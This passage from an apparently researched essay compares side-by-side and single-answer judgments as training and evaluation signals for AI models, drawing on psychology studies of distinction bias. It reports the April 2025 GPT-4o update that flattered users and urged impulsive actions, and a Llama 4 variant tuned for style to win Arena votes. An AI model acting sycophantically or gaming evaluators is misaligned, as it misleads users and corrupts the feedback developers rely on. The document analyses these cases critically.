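A ratio near 0 would show that separate scoring filters out style, while a ratio near 1 would mean that scores respond to the same things as choices, only more weakly. If neither kind of change moved the scores, the ratio would be meaningless, and the explanation would be that the scores are too coarse to register the changes. Neutral rewrites would show how much scores move when nothing important changes. Scoring answers shown in pairs would separate the effect of judging them together from the effect of giving scores instead of choosing.

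### Unstable choices and order effects

Comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to differences, but it doesn't make every choice meaningful. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers, deliberately close in quality, 50 times for each of 29 tasks, and score each answer separately 50 times. On average, 13.6% of choices went against the judge's own majority verdict, and for one task the figure was 56%. The average difference between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

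Most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. For half the tasks, no more than 4% of one judge's choices and 6% of the other's differed from the majority. Comparing answers therefore often produced a stable preference even when their scores were nearly equal, though a stable preference can still be based on something irrelevant. The scores had little room to differ because both answers averaged above 9 out of 10.

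The order of the answers can decide a close comparison. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judgments of relevance and found that swapping the order changed the verdict in about 24% to more than 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge. When the verdict stayed the same, every judge was right more than 85% of the time. A judge that rarely calls a tie may therefore look decisive when it sees each pair in one order, but often contradict itself when it sees the pair in both orders.

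Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this kind of inconsistency is less serious than it looks. They had six models compare school texts for readability and compare student essays, then measured how often each model gave the same verdict when the order of a pair was reversed. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the pairs furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 9% and 46%, yet its overall ranking matched teachers' judgments almost as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, a far more consistent model. Mistakes on close pairs do little harm to a long ranking because the texts are nearly equal and random errors tend to cancel out.

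This argument holds for ranking a fixed set of texts, where a small bias between texts of similar quality does little harm. It applies less well to training, where a consistent bias, such as a preference for assertiveness, becomes part of the reward.

A third answer can also change which of two answers a judge prefers. Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama models to rank three answers, then replaced one and asked again. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. Fixed scores for each answer could not produce these reversals, though ordinary instability in the models' judgments may account for some of them.

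### What carries over to human judges

Comparing probably makes people more sensitive too, in some form. In a study by Song and colleagues, translators marked shared errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. People can also give small differences too much weight when they compare options, which psychologists call distinction bias. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which assertive wording influenced human judgments too.

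The features that gain influence may differ between people and AI judges. In the speech study, both favoured louder clips in comparisons, but only the AI judges clearly favoured richer sentences. A developer who finds a distractor that sways an AI judge would need to test it on people before assuming it sways them too.

When an AI judge scores an answer separately, it still draws on reference points from training, which Marks and Vollberg call "globally-learned mappings". A language model has read a huge range of answers and can apply standards from them to a single one. It may therefore judge an isolated answer's completeness or depth more easily than a person who doesn't know what a full answer contains.

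But having reference points doesn't guarantee finely graded scores. The models in Marks and Vollberg's study were surely trained on a lot of text about money, yet their ratings of single amounts were still nearly a step function. A typical estimate of ρ for people is about 0.88, but it comes from choices between gambles, so it isn't directly comparable with the models' figure.

Human raters can also remember earlier answers, while an AI judge starts each request with no memory of earlier ones unless the developer includes its earlier ratings. Human raters may therefore be closer to the middle row of the table on money than to the first, and their separate ratings could be more sensitive than an AI judge's to small differences, including differences in style. Tripathi and colleagues tested only AI judges, so the 35% and 9% figures can't be applied to human raters without a new experiment.

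## Single-answer ratings and side-by-side votes in deployed systems

Ordinary users also judge answers in both formats, and far more of them do so than take part in any experiment. Two episodes in April 2025 show what such judgments can reward. OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on users' ratings of single answers, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Meta used a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released to reach second place on a public site where visitors vote for one of two answers.

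### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, which served ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, and began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

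OpenAI attributes only part of the problem to the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

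A new signal can weaken a penalty on flattery by diluting it or by rewarding flattery. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the new signal neither rewards nor penalizes flattery. Giving each signal half the weight cuts the penalty to half a point, even though no user rewarded flattery. If the new signal instead adds a point for flattery, the penalty disappears. OpenAI published no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so the size of each effect is unknown.

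OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the later account to mean that the company had never before used these ratings as an additional reward, and he called any use of them risky. Both descriptions could be accurate if earlier models learned from the ratings in some other way.

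One supportive reply to a business idea may be reasonable. A model that supports every idea is a problem, but a user would have to see many replies to notice it. Neither a thumbs up on one answer nor a choice between two answers to the same prompt can record that pattern.

### What the tests before release picked up

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. When each user sees only one version, an A/B test is also separate evaluation, because the experimenter compares the two groups but no user compares the two models. Such a test can therefore miss the same problems as the thumbs data that helped train the model. Similarly, the reward models in Bansal and colleagues' study did better on tests that matched their training format.

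OpenAI's test also included joint judgments. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the measures it uses in A/B tests, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns, but it didn't report these measures individually for this update. Users who saw both versions may also have preferred the flattering one.

Some expert testers, experienced model designers who spend a lot of time with each new model before launch, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

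The evaluability hypothesis could explain the testers' unease. Someone who has used many versions of a model knows its usual tone and can judge a new version against it, just as an ice cream seller can judge the size of a 7-ounce serving. But the testers also knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and they were looking for faults. Any of these differences could explain why they noticed something that did not show up in users' ratings.

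### Length and formatting in side-by-side votes

The voting site Arena was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors write their own prompts. They can vote that response A is better, that response B is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad, and they learn the models' names only after voting (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site estimated how far votes followed presentation. It added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

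P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in a style feature between the two answers, and γ is how strongly votes depend on that feature. For length, the researchers first divide the difference between the two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for more between short answers than between long ones. They then put all the features on a common scale.

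Length had a coefficient of 0.249, much higher than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). Between two equally strong models, one unit of extra length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of extra bold text raises it to only 50.5%. The formatting coefficients are small partly because the features overlap. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111.

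The table shows how some models' ranks changed in August 2024.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After controlling for style, three models that had shared sixth place ranked fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. This shows that style affects the ranking, but it doesn't show that voters were wrong. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For instance, working through a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so controlling for length gives the model too little credit for that answer.

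A later analysis by Arena added emoji and tone, using an AI model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them.

Votes on a separate French government site show a similar pattern with newer models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes in which one answer won. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other features of style. The same increase in length went with 8% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 17%. Unlike bold text, which readers can see at a glance, vocabulary is noticeable only by reading the answer.

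Controlling for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues did not find that the adjusted ranking tracked models' results on outside tests of ability more closely than the raw ranking, which it should have done if style were mainly a distraction. They recommend publishing both rankings.

### A model tuned for votes

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and pointed to its high position on LMArena. *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (Tech Edition, 2025) reports that the model in second place was an "experimental chat version", which Meta described elsewhere as optimized for conversationality. According to the same article, the version that developers could download ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it.

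LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The model also dropped in the ranking once LMArena controlled for style and tone, so these features probably account for some of its success. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so the fall from second to 32nd doesn't measure the effect of these features.

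The dispute was mainly about disclosure. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". LMArena then changed its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. Companies can still test several unreleased variants privately, and Arena shares conversation data with them.

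Developers can also train on the votes directly. Arena (2026) reports combining 5 million votes on images with scores against explicit criteria to train an image generator, which then reached second place on Arena's own image leaderboard. People chose its pictures more often in side-by-side comparisons, but this doesn't show how they would rate the same pictures one at a time.

### How Arena counts votes in 2026

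Arena's standard method for ranking text models now includes style control, but Arena also publishes the ranking without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula in August 2025 after finding that style affected search votes differently than text votes.

Arena has also started to check whether answers are true. For an analysis published in July 2026, it extracted checkable claims from about 130,000 text contests and had AI search agents estimate how likely each claim was to be correct. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores from votes and their scores for factual accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best did worse as accuracy received more weight. Users can now choose a ranking that weights accuracy at 25%, but it is not the default.

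This fits the earlier point that a second answer doesn't give a judge the facts needed to verify the first. But the accuracy score is also biased. It averages the probability that each claim in an answer is true, so an answer with one safe claim can score higher than one with nine correct claims and one mistake. Some of the gap between votes and accuracy may come from voters reasonably preferring the more informative answer.

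Arena also defends some of style's influence, writing that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." It is concerned that good presentation may hide errors, which a separate fact check can catch more directly than a correction for length or bold text.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

To choose "both are bad", a voter who sees two answers has to judge them against a standard for what is acceptable, as someone clicking thumbs down would. This is unusual in joint evaluation. Chen and colleagues used this option to study how standards change, analysing 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

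For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes averaged 17.1% of the sample. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues also found the rise among repeat voters, though they identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

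Voters had apparently become harder to satisfy as better models appeared, without changing their minds about which of two old models was better. If the same happens with single answers, a thumbs down in 2024 reflects a somewhat higher standard than one in 2023, and a developer who pools ratings from both years will mistake a change in users' standards for a change in the model. This drift is not a joint–separate reversal, because voters always saw both answers.

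### What else differed

Both formats have rewarded features that please people. Single-answer ratings probably favored agreeable answers in ChatGPT, and side-by-side votes on Arena favored long, well-formatted, cheerful ones. Neither case isolates the effect of evaluation mode, because the two systems differ in several other ways.

| | ChatGPT thumbs | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Users who choose to click during ordinary use | Mostly visitors who chose to compare models |
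| Possible responses | Up or down | A, B, tie or both bad, with some forced choices since 2026 |
| Reading required | One answer | Two answers |
| Who wrote the prompt | The user | The user |
| What the judge knows | Which product wrote the answer | Nothing about the models until after voting |
| How developers use it | As one of several reward signals | As a public ranking to compete on, and sometimes as training data |

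A change at Arena shows that who votes can matter even when the voting format stays the same. In March 2026, the site began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models. It discards cases where users skip the vote, so every counted vote is a choice of A or B. Arena found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. It now corrects for both. On the French site, by contrast, where people had come to compare models, the first answer won 49.9% of the time.

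The time people spend is harder to compare. A careful vote takes longer than a careful thumbs up because there is twice as much to read, but voters may not be careful. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some users of the French site may not read both answers and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead. The preference for long answers on Arena could therefore come from people who compared both answers closely and found more in the longer one, or from people who barely compared them.

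Users wrote their own prompts in both systems, while in most of the experiments hired raters or AI judges read requests from strangers. Who wrote the prompts therefore can't explain a difference between the two systems, but it may explain a difference between them and the experiments. A person who asks about their own business plan knows better than a stranger what would help, but also has more reason to enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant. Both systems may therefore reward flattery more than paid labelers would, whichever format the labelers used.

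The A/B test of the GPT-4o update could have come closer to isolating the effect of evaluation mode, since OpenAI's usual measures include both thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users had given the new version better thumbs ratings but preferred the old one side by side, that would suggest a reversal. OpenAI would still need to know whether the same kinds of users had given both types of feedback, and whether the two-option thumbs rating had hidden differences that a direct comparison revealed.

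## Which judgment has the better claim to be the target

Even if OpenAI had found a reversal in its tests of GPT-4o, it would still have had to decide which result to trust, because a reversal shows only that two judgments conflict. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) separates this internal inconsistency from a substantive one, in which people fail to choose what is best for them. To show that a judgment is substantively wrong, a researcher needs an independent standard for what is best, and people disagree about where that standard should come from.

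### The case for comparing

Comparing options can stop judges from preferring one that is plainly worse, as it did in the ice cream study. Hsee and colleagues cite such results in favour of joint evaluation. Their argument rests on dominance, the principle that if A is at least as good as B in every respect and better in one, A should not rank lower. A reward model violates this principle if it lowers an answer's score for including one more correct and useful point, even if it reproduces separate ratings perfectly.

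A person who sees only one option can't be blamed for overlooking a better one, but a reward model's scores rank many answers to the same prompt. Alexander and Kling (2026) make a similar point about AI advisers in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. They had six language models advise a household on whether to vote for water-quality policies at various tax levels, with each vote in a separate request. They argue that a person who would pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more may just find the policy hard to judge, but an adviser who recommends paying less has made an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o made this error in five of eight comparisons, valuing an improvement across a whole region below the same improvement in one local area within it.

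The two newest models in the study passed every dominance test that Alexander and Kling could score, yet one valued the policies at about four times what people did, and the other at about six times. A dominance test can reveal a bad ranking, but passing it doesn't show that the values are right. It also can't rank most pairs of answers, because one answer is seldom better in every respect. An answer that makes an extra point, for example, takes longer to read.

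Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is usually better because it makes trade-offs explicit. A labeler choosing between a thorough, dry answer and a warm, thin one has to decide how much thoroughness to give up for warmth. Labelers who each rate only one of the answers don't have to make that trade-off. Hsee and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which Frisch and Jones asked people about past decisions that had turned out very well or very badly. The two kinds of decision differed most in whether people had considered alternatives. However, people may remember their bad decisions as hastier than they were, and someone can consider alternatives without judging them side by side.

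People can still make a trade-off badly when it is explicit. It was explicit in both the neighbour study and the gender study, and comparing options moved people towards their own gain in the first and away from a stereotype in the second.

Joint evaluation also uses more information, but the extra information is only about how one answer differs from another. Someone who compares the two music dictionaries learns that one has twice as many entries, but may never look up any of the extra ones. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to value the extra entries as much as people did when comparing the dictionaries.

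### Choosing between two, living with one

Hsee and colleagues describe an audio shop that sells two models of loudspeaker at the same price. One looks attractive. The other is ugly but has slightly less distortion, which most people can hear only by switching between the two. Shoppers do that, and many buy the ugly pair. At home they have no other speakers to compare them with, so the better sound gives them no extra pleasure. But they see the speakers every day, so they might have been happier with the attractive pair.

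The example is hypothetical, but Hsee and Zhang tested the idea behind it. They define distinction bias as the tendency of people comparing options to overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. They expect this bias for differences of degree, such as a salary of $60,000 or $70,000, but not for differences of kind, such as an interesting job or a tedious one, because people can tell good from bad without a comparison.

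In their first experiment, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group considered four sales figures together and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. Four other groups each considered only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness, joint evaluation | Happiness, separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
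| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

As sales rose from 80 to 240 copies, happiness rose by 5.2 points in joint evaluation and by 0.7 in separate evaluation. From 0 to 80 copies, it rose by 1.7 points in joint evaluation and by 5.0 in separate evaluation. Comparing the outcomes exaggerated the differences among the good ones and made the step from failure to modest success look small. Part of this could come from the response scale, since people who rate four outcomes on one form tend to spread their answers out. When the researchers replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, which students can easily judge without comparison, the joint and separate results were almost the same.

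In a second experiment with 360 students, some compared four tasks and predicted how each would make them feel, while others did one task and reported how they felt. The tasks were to read 10 or 25 positive words, such as "love", or 10 or 25 negative ones, such as "hatred". Students who compared the tasks expected to feel happier after reading 25 positive words than after reading 10, by 6.73 to 6.03. Those who read the words reported 6.27 and 6.69, a difference small enough to be chance. Students who predicted their feelings about a single task gave answers close to the real experiences, so the error seems to come from comparing the tasks rather than from predicting in general.

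The third experiment is the most relevant to labeling, because some participants chose for other people. The participants were 243 students at a university on China's east coast. One option was to write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. One group chose for strangers who would never learn of the alternative, and was told to pick the option that would make the strangers happiest. About 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate, as did 65% of those who chose for themselves. But among students who were given one option without choosing, those who wrote about a success were happier, averaging 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.71 for those who wrote about a failure. The size of the chocolate made no reliable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

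A hired labeler compares two answers on behalf of someone who will see only one. Hsee and Zhang argue that agents such as lawyers and policymakers can choose badly for the people they serve, even when they mean well and share those people's tastes, because the agents compare options while the people they serve experience only one.

Distinction bias probably isn't the whole explanation for the chocolate result. Students who chose for themselves also predicted, on average, that the task would change their happiness by 3.1 points and the chocolate by 1.3. They overestimated the chocolate's effect, but even these predictions favoured writing about the success. Hsee and Zhang also describe lay rationalism, a tendency to choose whatever looks more rational, such as the larger amount. In an earlier study, most people chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a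 heart, though most expected to enjoy the heart more. To check whether lay rationalism explained their own result, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which option would make others happier, and 66% named the failure with the larger chocolate. That supports distinction bias, but the sample is small.

The replication evidence is also incomplete. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2021 and found the same pattern in the study of poems. *Distinction Bias*, FORRT's entry in a database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. Participants in the poem study only imagined how they would feel, so replicating it confirms that joint and separate judgments differ but doesn't show which better predicts real experience.

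### A user who reads one answer

Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, like the loudspeaker owner at home. The argument from experience applies to qualities that affect people while they read. A labeler may notice that one answer has slightly smoother transitions only because the other is on the screen, and a user who gets either answer alone will probably never notice. A condescending tone, however, will annoy that user without any comparison. For such qualities, separate ratings are closer to what the user experiences, and a reward model trained on choices between answers could give a lot of weight to polish that users don't notice.

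The argument fails when an answer matters because of what it leads people to do. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets a clear, kind answer that is wrong. The user is satisfied while reading it, falls ill the following week, and may never connect the two. The mistake causes harm whether or not anyone notices it. Hsee and colleagues limit their own argument similarly, applying it mainly to decisions whose purpose is a good consumption experience.

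Experienced utility is how good an outcome is for a person while they live with it. In the medical example it includes the illness, which a rating given right after reading the answer leaves out. The loudspeaker argument therefore supports judging the consequences of a single answer on their own terms, whereas a thumbs up records a judgment of its text. The two judgments are nearly the same for a joke or a poem, but can differ greatly for medical, legal or financial advice.

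Joint evaluation has a better claim when the user suffers from an omission that only a comparison would reveal. A user who is told four of a drug's seven side effects may be content with the list and still be worse off for not knowing the other three. The user can't compare that list with a fuller one, but a labeler who sees both can do so on the user's behalf. Joint evaluation doesn't help if both answers contain the same mistake.

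Some users do compare answers, by asking for another, trying a second chatbot or showing the result to a colleague. Hsee and Zhang advise people to choose in the same mode in which they will experience the result. That usually means judging an option alone, but their exception is a party dress, which people will compare with other dresses. Similarly, a cover letter may seem excellent to its writer on its own, but if an employer will read it in a stack of fifty, its value depends on how it compares with the others.

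### When the answer depends on the goal

In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects both separate and joint evaluation as general standards. He argues that separate evaluation can hide a characteristic that matters to people's welfare, because they can't tell what a given value of it means. Joint evaluation gives people more information, but that doesn't guarantee a better judgment, because an easily seen difference between the options can make a characteristic that hardly matters seem important.

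Sellers can exploit either weakness. According to Sunstein, a seller whose customers see one product should display good features they can evaluate, such as an intact cover, and describe the poor ones in a form they can't, such as a distortion of 0.01%. If customers compare products, the seller should make it easy to compare them on something that sounds important, whether or not it affects their lives. A language model trained against a reward model is under similar pressure, though it has no intention to deceive. Separate ratings reward answers with obvious strengths and hard-to-see gaps, while side-by-side choices reward whatever makes an answer look better than its rival.

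Sunstein concludes that whether joint or separate evaluation is better depends on the task, such as improving consumers' welfare, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He thinks that judging an option against the full range of relevant alternatives would often be much better than either, but is frequently impractical. Hsee and colleagues also conclude that the choice depends on the goal. They think joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, while separate evaluation may be better when the goal is a good experience and people will experience only one option. Hsee and Zhang note that an admissions officer looking for the applicants with the greatest academic potential should compare them, because the purpose is not the officer's own enjoyment.

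This is more useful than a general rule, but it leaves open which goal to adopt. A developer has to decide whether an answer about diet should please the reader, inform them or improve their health. The best answer can differ between these goals, and knowing the evaluation mode doesn't help the developer choose one.

Shafir argues in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (2003) that people live through events one at a time but usually form ideas about what is right by imagining an event alongside its alternatives. Hsee and colleagues report Shafir's conclusion that policies drawn up by comparing cases may serve single cases badly. Suppose the people who write a chatbot's guidelines compare a blunt warning with a gentle one and decide that bluntness is better because it is clearer. A frightened user who receives only the blunt warning may stop reading, because the comparison gave the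 writers little sense of how that warning would feel on its own.

But strong feelings about a single case can also lead people away from a rule they have good reason to keep, and this worry is just as serious. Shafir's observation is a reason to test guidelines on people who see only one case, but it doesn't show that their reactions should overrule the guidelines.

### Is there a preference to recover?

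Calling one judgment more accurate assumes that people already have a preference for it to measure. In a 1995 review, the psychologist Paul Slovic retold a story from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Applied to values, the third umpire's view is that people construct many of their preferences while answering a question. Slovic's earlier experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein on how people choose between gambles and price them had helped support this view.

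Shafir takes the same position, and reports an experiment that is hard to explain as noise in reporting a fixed ranking. Tversky and Shafir paid 80 students $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire, then let half of them exchange the money for a metal pen, and 25% kept the money. The other half could exchange it for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, and 53% kept the money. If a student prefers the metal pen to $1.50, adding the plastic pens as an option gives no reason to prefer the money. Shafir attributes the result to the difficulty of choosing between the pens. All the students could see all their options, so the instability lies within joint evaluation, and joint choices can't be a plain record of preferences that existed beforehand.

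Other reversals look more like people failing to apply a value they already had. Students in the CD-changer study seem to have cared about sound quality all along, since learning the range of distortion was enough to remove the reversal. In such cases, a developer can reasonably treat the reversal as a measurement problem and look for a format or reference information that lets people apply their own standard.

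If the question partly creates the preference, more careful measurement won't settle which judgment should be the target. The choice of format then partly determines the values that a reward model learns, so the developer needs to justify it in some other way, such as by its consequences. This may apply to only some of a labeler's preferences, since the same person may have a firm view about insults but no settled view about how much detail is worth an extra minute of reading.

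A constructed preference isn't necessarily irrational. The traditional theory of rational choice requires all of a person's beliefs and desires to fit together. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim argues that the evidence on constructed preferences seriously challenges this requirement, and defends a more limited one: coherence relative to a goal. On that view, a person could rationally prefer one answer when the goal is quick reassurance and another when the goal is a thorough plan. A single reward score can't represent both rankings unless the prompt reveals which goal applies.

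### Counting only some choices

Economists have a way to draw conclusions about welfare without deciding what people truly want. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each decision by a set of options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as a default setting or exposure to an arbitrary number, that may affect what people choose but that someone deciding on their behalf shouldn't count as part of the options. Evaluation mode fits this definition well, because an answer is the same whether it appears alone or beside another.

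They then define an unambiguous ranking:

x P* y if people never choose y when x is available

Suppose a labeler picks A over C side by side but gives C the higher separate rating. If a developer counts the ratings as a choice of C under another ancillary condition, neither answer is unambiguously better, and the pair stays unranked. A reward model trained under this rule would learn only from preferences that appear in both formats. Only about a quarter of the pairs that people judged for Bansal and colleagues would qualify. The rule would discard many ties as well as the reversals, and format would hardly matter for most of the pairs it kept.

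The theory is built on choices, however, and separate ratings are not really choices between A and C. The theory fits better when a user sees one answer and either keeps it or asks for a new one. Suppose the user keeps C and asks to replace A when shown each alone, but picks A when shown both. These choices form a loop: C beats a new answer, a new answer beats A, and A beats C. Bernheim and Rangel avoid such loops by also requiring a choice from all three options. If the user picks A from the three, A still ranks above C, but A and a new answer become unranked because each was chosen when the other was available. If the user picks C, A and C become unranked instead. The separate judgments can therefore matter only through choices the user makes with both answers available.

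Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those people make when a situation confuses or manipulates them. A developer might exclude the separate rating of a labeler who didn't understand a technical figure, or a side-by-side choice that depended on an assertive tone. This would narrow the disagreement in many cases. But a developer needs a reason for each exclusion and can't get it from the choices themselves. Bernheim and Rangel show this with the example of someone who plans one thing in advance and picks another when the time comes. That pattern fits both the view that the advance plan is wiser because temptation is far away and the view that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment.

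Bernheim and Rangel are also wary of replacing choices with a measure of how people feel, because it would let an analyst overrule what people choose. This conflicts directly with Hsee and Zhang's chocolate experiment, which uses reported happiness to judge whether a choice is good. If most labelers would still pick the larger chocolate after seeing the results, Bernheim and Rangel's framework gives that choice weight that Hsee and Zhang's does not.

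### Showing people their own reversal

A researcher could ask people which of their own judgments they stand by. Each person would rate A and C on different days, choose between them later, and then review all three judgments. If people consistently kept the joint choice for completeness and the separate ratings for tone, developers would have a reason, independent of the developers' own values, to treat the two qualities differently. Nobody appears to have run this test on AI answers.

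The closest data Shafir reports are about compensation for crime victims. In a 1986 experiment, Miller and McFarland described a man who lost the use of his right arm after being shot in a robbery. Some people read that the robbery happened at his regular shop. Others read that it happened at a shop he rarely visited, where he had gone because his usual one was closed. The second group awarded him about $100,000 more, probably because it was easier to imagine him escaping harm. When other people saw both versions, 90% thought the victims should receive the same amount.

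This is strong evidence that people consider the choice of shop irrelevant once they notice it. The case for the joint judgment is persuasive here because people can state a principle behind it, that the injury is the same. But the people who saw both versions had not first made separate awards, so the study doesn't show how people respond to their own inconsistency.

The endorsement test is also biased, because showing people both options puts them in joint evaluation. Shoppers who hear both loudspeakers and then learn about the reversal may still insist on the better sound because they can hear the difference. A fairer test would also ask some people the same question after they had lived with one option for a while, and ask others about the attribute without showing them any options, for example whether an assertive tone should count in an answer's favour. Agreement between these two groups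 and the people who saw both options would be much better evidence than the judgment of those who saw both options alone.

### Doubts about preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that a preference ordering leaves out the reasons and concepts that give values their meaning, and that some values can't be placed on one scale. Rational choice theory also doesn't show which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

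On this view, the target is a standard for doing the job properly, not either mode of judgment. A medical assistant should mention a dangerous drug interaction because doing the job properly requires it, regardless of whether users rate the answer highly or labelers choose it. Judgments are then evidence of whether an answer meets the standard, and a developer can use whichever mode best detects a particular failure. This view handles the case of the wrong medical answer better than an appeal to either kind of preference.

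Using agreed standards doesn't remove evaluation mode from the problem, because people have to agree on the standards and someone has to apply them. Davidai and Shafir (2020), in *Are ‘nudges’ getting a fair shot?*, studied opinions about nudges, policies that steer behaviour without much deliberation, such as automatic enrolment. They found that the preference for traditional policies such as information campaigns, which many researchers had concluded people hold, depends on whether people evaluate the policies jointly or separately. The public might likewise favour different rules for a chatbot depending on whether it saw one proposal or several.

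These arguments favor joint judgment for some qualities and separate judgment for others. The table lists the mode with the better claim for each quality, assuming that the developer wants to serve the user and avoid harming others.

| Kind of attribute | Mode with the better claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, readability and other qualities people feel while reading | Separate | Users read one answer, and comparison can magnify differences they would never notice |
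| Useful points that an answer leaves out | Joint | Users lose by the omission even though they can't see it |
| An advantage that comes at no cost in any other respect | Joint | Ranking the worse answer higher is a mistake, whatever people's tastes |
| The size of a benefit or harm, including to other people | Joint | Amounts are hard to judge alone, and their effects don't depend on the reader noticing them |
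| Details that people agree should be irrelevant, such as a victim's choice of shop | Joint, if it makes the rule easier to apply | People can see that the cases differ only in that detail |
| How an answer will fare against rivals, as with a cover letter | Joint | Its eventual reader will compare it too |
| Conflicts between values, such as kindness and bluntness | Neither by default | The choice depends on the goal, and people may construct the preference as they answer |
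| Factual truth and hidden dangers | Neither without checking | A mistake does harm whether or not the judge detects it |
| Effects that build up over many conversations, such as those of constant flattery | Neither from a single answer or pair | The harm comes from a pattern that one judgment can't capture |

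## Ways of collecting feedback that reduce the divergence

A developer who prefers separate judgments of tone and joint judgments of completeness can change either format to reduce its distortion. No single change addresses all the causes, which are missing reference points in separate evaluation, irrelevant differences that stand out in joint evaluation, coarse scales, and noise.

### Reference information for a judge who sees one answer

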